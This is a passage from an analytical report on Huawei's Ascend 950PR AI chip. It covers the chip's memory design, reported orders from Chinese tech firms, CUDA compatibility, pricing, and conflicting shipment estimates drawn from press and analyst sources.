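Huawei does have a custom HBM in development, and is due to present a research paper on one in February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a major chip design meeting. *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the design includes memory controllers and has five bonded layers. According to the research paper's title, it has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4. *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) explains that the conference accepts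 only papers with measurements from real chips. Acceptance doesn't mean Huawei can mass-produce the memory.

Any link between that memory and the Ascend chips is unclear, according to 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. The memory's specifications are a poor match for HiBL. If every layer held 4 GB, the capacity of the advanced DDR5 die that CXMT will present at the same conference, a stack would hold at most 20 GB. The 950PR would then need seven stacks, with more than 28,000 data lines. Each line would need to run at only about 0.45 billion bits per second to produce a total of 1.6 TB/s, while Samsung's new HBM4E runs at 17 billion. Building such a wide connection to run it that slowly would make little sense, so the design more likely belongs to a later or faster chip.

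### What Huawei gains by avoiding HBM

Patel and colleagues described the problem ten days before Xu's keynote. They thought China's factories could make enough processor dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that Huawei could not finish even 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM. They rejected LPDDR and graphics memory as substitutes because they considered both unsuitable for large-scale inference and for leading language models that rely on reinforcement learning.

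The 950PR partly gets around their objection. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of answers, and large-scale inference both involve a lot of decode, which customers can run on other chips. If Epoch AI is right about HiBL, Huawei can use processor dies that it would otherwise have had to hold until it had HBM for them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, half of them 950PRs. Each 950PR would save 128 GB of HBM, nearly enough for another 950DT.

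The 950PR is slow at decode, so customers who generate long answers still need chips with HBM. A large supply of 950PRs eases the shortage only for work that is mostly prefill, and the number of decode chips limits other work.

That shortage was still severe in late 2026. CXMT had begun making HBM3E but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) cited a Reuters report that CXMT would start HBM3E production within two months. The Information was probably referring to trial production and Reuters to regular production. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) says CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027 and that Huawei's rivals Cambricon and T-Head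 are testing the memory, so Huawei may have to share the supply.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, hundreds of thousands of 950PRs must use either foreign HBM or another type of memory. The stockpile estimates make another type of memory more likely.

Huawei seems to expect the shortage to continue. According to a report by The Information, cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT, due in early 2027, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The report relied on smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain. Both Korean companies said they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the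 report is right, Huawei's decision to release the 960DT before the 960PR may reflect access to smuggled memory more than growing Chinese production.

Cheaper memory matters because HBM3E has become expensive. In the same report, a Shenzhen broker said one unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than an entire 950PR card sold for in September.

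### What a teardown would show

A teardown could answer most of these questions. TechInsights (2025), a company that takes chips apart to study them, finished its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. A teardown of that chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. No one appears to have published a similar study of the 950PR, although customers have had samples since January 2026.

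The methods for physically examining a chip's memory are well established. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* maps every die in a stack of Micron's HBM3E using X-rays, electron microscopes and cross-sections. On the 950PR, the same methods would show whether the memory shares an interposer with the processor and whether vertical connections run through the memory dies. A shared interposer or vertical connections would support Huawei's description, while separate packages with far fewer data lines, mounted further from the processor, would support Epoch AI's. Analysts could also measure the packages and calculate the bandwidth density. Markings on the dies, or the size of their memory cells, might identify the manufacturer.

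## Who is buying the 950PR, and how many have shipped?

Three of China's largest internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, have ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs, according to unnamed sources. None of the three appears to have confirmed this, and Huawei has not published a shipment figure for the chip.

### The reported orders

A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg in late March 2026 cited two people who said that customers' tests of the 950PR had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. They and a third person said tech companies intended to use the chip more widely than the 910C, which Huawei had struggled to sell in large quantities to big private companies. Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba did not reply to Reuters.

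The Information soon reported, citing five people with direct knowledge of the purchases, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already placed bulk orders totalling hundreds of thousands of units. The companies were preparing for DeepSeek V4, a language model able to run on Huawei's latest chips. They wanted to sell access to the model through their cloud services and build it into their own apps. The 950DT was still months away, so anyone who wanted to serve V4 on its release had to use another chip for decode or accept slow decode on the 950PR.

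By September, three people had told Reuters that Huawei was ByteDance's largest domestic chip supplier, ahead of Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. ByteDance did not respond. One source said Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units for the year. If the ranking is by number of chips, Huawei must be supplying more than 100,000. But the ranking may be by value, and Huawei's total would include 910Cs as well as 950PRs.

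Other large Ascend orders are for a different chip or an unspecified model, so they aren't clear evidence of demand for the 950PR. DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 chips for a data center in Inner Mongolia is for the 950DT, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). Among state-owned phone carriers, China Mobile has ordered more than 72,000 Ascend cards in two rounds, and China Telecom has a pool of about 10,000 cards in Ascend 950 supernodes, according to 中财网's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026), a digest of brokers' research. The digest doesn't list the exact chip model for either carrier.

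The prices don't help identify the China Mobile cards. The same digest values the two purchases at 11.7 billion yuan, or about 160,000 yuan per card. Two days later, 中财网's *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (2026) valued the purchases at about 30 billion yuan, or more than 410,000 yuan per card. Even the lower figure is twice the price of a 950PR card, but the price of a supernode also covers servers and networking.

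### Why buyers changed their minds

Reuters' March sources said customers were happier with the 950PR's software and response speeds, though the chip offered only a small improvement in raw computing power over the 910C. It is slower than the 910C in some number formats. The sources did not say how customers measured response speed, but a prefill chip should do well if customers meant the wait before an answer begins.

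Demand was also growing for inference, and especially for prefill, the work the chip does best. Chinese companies were shifting from developing models to deploying them, and the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, added to the demand.

Buyers had few good alternatives because the US government had banned the sale of many Nvidia AI chips in China. It allowed sales of the H200 in 2025, with conditions that could limit the quantity. In March, China had recently approved the chip too, but it was unclear when it would be allowed into the country.

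In October, the same three companies also had more than 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500s on order, according to a Reuters report cited in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that complies with US export rules, and the companies planned to use it mainly for inference. Their orders were four times the number of 950PRs Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

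The comparison probably exaggerates their preference for Nvidia. One source said Nvidia had warned partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders, and buyers who expect that have a reason to order more than they need. At that rate, the three companies would get between 150,000 and 300,000 cards, with commercial deliveries starting in 2027. The prices are similar, at about $11,400 for the Nvidia card and roughly $12,000 for a 950PR by September. Huawei's advantages are that its chip was available sooner and that Washington can't stop the sale.

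### What CUDA compatibility means in practice

Reuters' sources said the 950PR is more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and that developers could move their models to the chip more easily. This does not mean that CUDA programs run on the chip unchanged.

The work needed to move a model to Ascend depends on how the company wrote it. Most developers use PyTorch, a software library that breaks a model into standard operations and runs each one with code written for the chip. A model that uses only standard operations can move fairly easily, because CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, supplies its own versions of them. Custom kernels, small programs that engineers write in CUDA to speed up particular steps, are the hard part because engineers have to rewrite them for CANN and tune them again. The 950's CUDA-like SIMT mode should make the rewriting easier by letting programmers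 keep more of a kernel's original structure.

Companies can also avoid CUDA by writing kernels in a language that works on several brands of chip. In February 2026, Huawei announced that it had made all of CANN open source. It said CANN supports two such languages, Triton and TileLang, as well as vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. A company that already uses these tools has less CUDA code to replace.

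Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, thinks this shift has removed most of Nvidia's software advantage. In a discussion with journalists summarised in *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), Liao said CUDA had been an overwhelming advantage only two years earlier, because a generation of researchers had grown up with it. Models have since become so complex and fine-grained that plain PyTorch no longer runs them efficiently. The leading labs therefore have to write large kernels anyway, increasingly in newer languages, and Liao said they care less about CUDA than they did. Liao also said Huawei's software was close to parity with Nvidia's.

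Epoch AI disagrees, calling CANN "far less mature" than CUDA and years behind it. Its main example is DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. This is a serious failure, though not a very direct test of the 950PR. DeepSeek used older chips, and training, which keeps many chips working together for weeks, is much harder than running a finished model.

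Epoch AI's observation that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it is more relevant, and the October orders support it. But Epoch AI also thinks CANN could catch up. Labs that are short of chips have a strong incentive to make their models run well on Ascends, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its software.

Huawei's own figures suggest that few people outside the company are developing for its AI chips so far. Wang Tao said in September that the chips' ecosystem had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 中财网 reports that 61% of CANN developers are from outside Huawei. If that share applies to Wang's figure, only about 3,200 outsiders work with the software in a typical month. Developers have trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend chips, according to 黄's *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*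 (2026).

Liao and Epoch AI may partly be talking about different customers. ByteDance and Alibaba can afford engineers to write and tune kernels for a new chip. A smaller company has to rely on existing software, so CANN's immaturity gives it a much stronger reason to stay with Nvidia.

### What the chip costs

In March, sources told Reuters that Huawei would charge about 50,000 yuan for a 950PR card and about 70,000 for a premium version with HBM. Five sources later told The Information that the price had risen 20% in recent weeks. In September, two people told Reuters that the card had sold for roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and now cost more than 80,000.

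These figures aren't quite consistent. Huawei was only sending out samples in January, so there was hardly a normal selling price at the start of the year, and 60,000 yuan is more than the price Reuters reported in March. The September sources may have been thinking of the spring, when sales began. A 20% rise on 50,000 yuan gives exactly 60,000. In that case, the price rose by at least 60% between March and September, about twice the increase Reuters reported. Alternatively, 60,000 yuan may have been an average of the two versions, or what some buyers paid through resellers.

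Even at 80,000 yuan, the 950PR is cheaper than Huawei's alternatives. By September, the older 910C had reached more than 110,000 yuan, and Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, a 950PR card provides 2.5 to 3 times as much FP4 arithmetic per yuan as a 950DT, which is a strong reason to buy it for prefill.

For decode, the 950PR more surprisingly offers more memory bandwidth for the money than the 950DT. The 950PR card has 1.4 TB/s, or 17.5 GB/s per thousand yuan, compared with at most 16 GB/s per thousand yuan for the 950DT. A customer could buy three 950PRs for the price of one 950DT and get slightly more bandwidth. But the three cards would use more power, and the slow links between them would delay a large model spread across them.

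This result depends on customers paying 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, and the largest may pay less. AsiaAI.FYI estimates DeepSeek's order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip, less than half of Reuters' price of about $37,000. At $16,000, the 950DT would offer about twice as much bandwidth per yuan as the 950PR. The $16,000 may cover only the chip, not the rest of the card, or it may be a poor estimate.

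### Plans, estimates and counts

Most of the numbers in news reports about the 950PR are plans or estimates, and the ones based on actual shipments also include other Ascend chips.

| Figure | What it covers | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| About 750,000 | 950PRs in 2026 | Huawei's plan, from two unnamed sources |
| 1.5 million | All Ascends in 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 1.5 million | All Ascends in 2026 | Huawei's expectation, reported by the Wall Street Journal |
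| 572,000 | All Huawei AI accelerators, first half of 2026 | Reported shipments, original source unknown |
| More than 1,000 | Supernodes with the 910C | Huawei's statement |

Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. It estimated the 910C and 950DT figures from the supply of HBM, but took the 950PR figure, which is half the total, from press reports of Huawei's plan. The Wall Street Journal's figure also reflects what Huawei expects, so the close match between the two totals is weak evidence that Huawei will make this many chips.

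Revenue offers a rough check. The Financial Times published a forecast of $12 billion for Huawei's AI chip revenue. At 60,000 yuan each, 750,000 950PRs would bring in 45 billion yuan ($6 billion to $7 billion). That is a little over half the forecast, which seems reasonable for a chip that makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

The rest of Epoch AI's mix is harder to fit within the forecast. Selling 430,000 910Cs at 90,000 yuan each, their price at the start of the year, would bring the total to about 84 billion yuan, or roughly $12 billion. The 320,000 950DTs would add another $6.4 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. Timing may explain some of this gap, because Huawei could make many 950DTs in late 2026 and sell them in 2027. Huawei may also give large customers discounts or keep chips for its own cloud, or it may have expected to sell fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates. The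 forecast is compatible with 750,000 950PRs, but also with far fewer 950PRs and more of the expensive 950DTs.

The closest figure to a 950PR shipment count comes from 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), which reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and held 28% of the Chinese market. The article does not name its original source or break the total down by chip. The 950PR had only just entered mass production, so most of the 572,000 were probably older models. But Epoch AI puts 910C production at no more than 430,000 for all of 2026. If that is right, at least 142,000 of the accelerators were 950PRs, 910Cs made in 2025, or other older Ascend chips.

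The best evidence on the 950PR itself comes from Eric Xu's discussion with journalists during the Huawei Connect conference in September, which 母 summarised. Xu said that the number of 950PRs on the market so far was not large, and that supply was limiting sales, with Huawei delivering as many Ascends as it could make.

Huawei could still have met its target after a slow start, because Reuters' sources had expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. But if it had shipped 200,000 chips by the end of September, for example, it would have needed to ship more than 180,000 a month to reach 750,000 by the end of the year. No count of 950PR shipments seems to have appeared between October and early December.

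### The thousand supernodes

At the same conference, Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers. According to AsiaOne, Wang did not name the customers, break down the shipments or say how many chips a supernode contains.

These 1,000 systems use the 910C. 黄 reports the figure as a count of 910C systems, and Xu also described them as 910C supernodes, which hold up to 384 chips each. A thousand full-size systems would contain 384,000 910Cs and no 950PRs. Some news reports mixed up the two generations because Wang also said that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use. For example, 董's *华为全联接大会* describes the 1,000 systems as Ascend 950s.

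Wang's statement about the 950 supernodes is also hard to reconcile with what Xu told journalists. Xu said that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing and that Huawei would not supply them in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use at scale in September, most of them should have contained 950PRs, but Xu had said there were not many of those either. Wang may have been using "at scale" loosely.

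### The cloud service

Customers can also rent Ascend 950s from Huawei's cloud business. The service opened in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei's announcements refer only to the "Ascend 950", so the service may not include 950PRs.

The specifications suggest that the cluster uses the 950DT. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes a cluster of 1,024 cards for training large models, with the same FP8 rating as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Per card, that is slightly more than the best 950PR can reach, although Huawei may have rounded the total up. The cluster's 256 TB of memory doesn't help identify the chip. It comes to about 250 GB per card, more than either chip has, so it must include memory elsewhere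 in the system.

Huawei also said in June that the 950DT would come to its cloud later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise*. In November, a 950DT cluster for overseas clients began operating in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei built the cluster with several other Chinese companies, and the cluster may or may not be part of the same cloud service.

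The main reason for doubt is that Xu said 950DT supernodes were still in testing less than two weeks before the service opened in China. Huawei could have started with a small number of early 950DTs, or used 950PRs at first and added 950DTs later.
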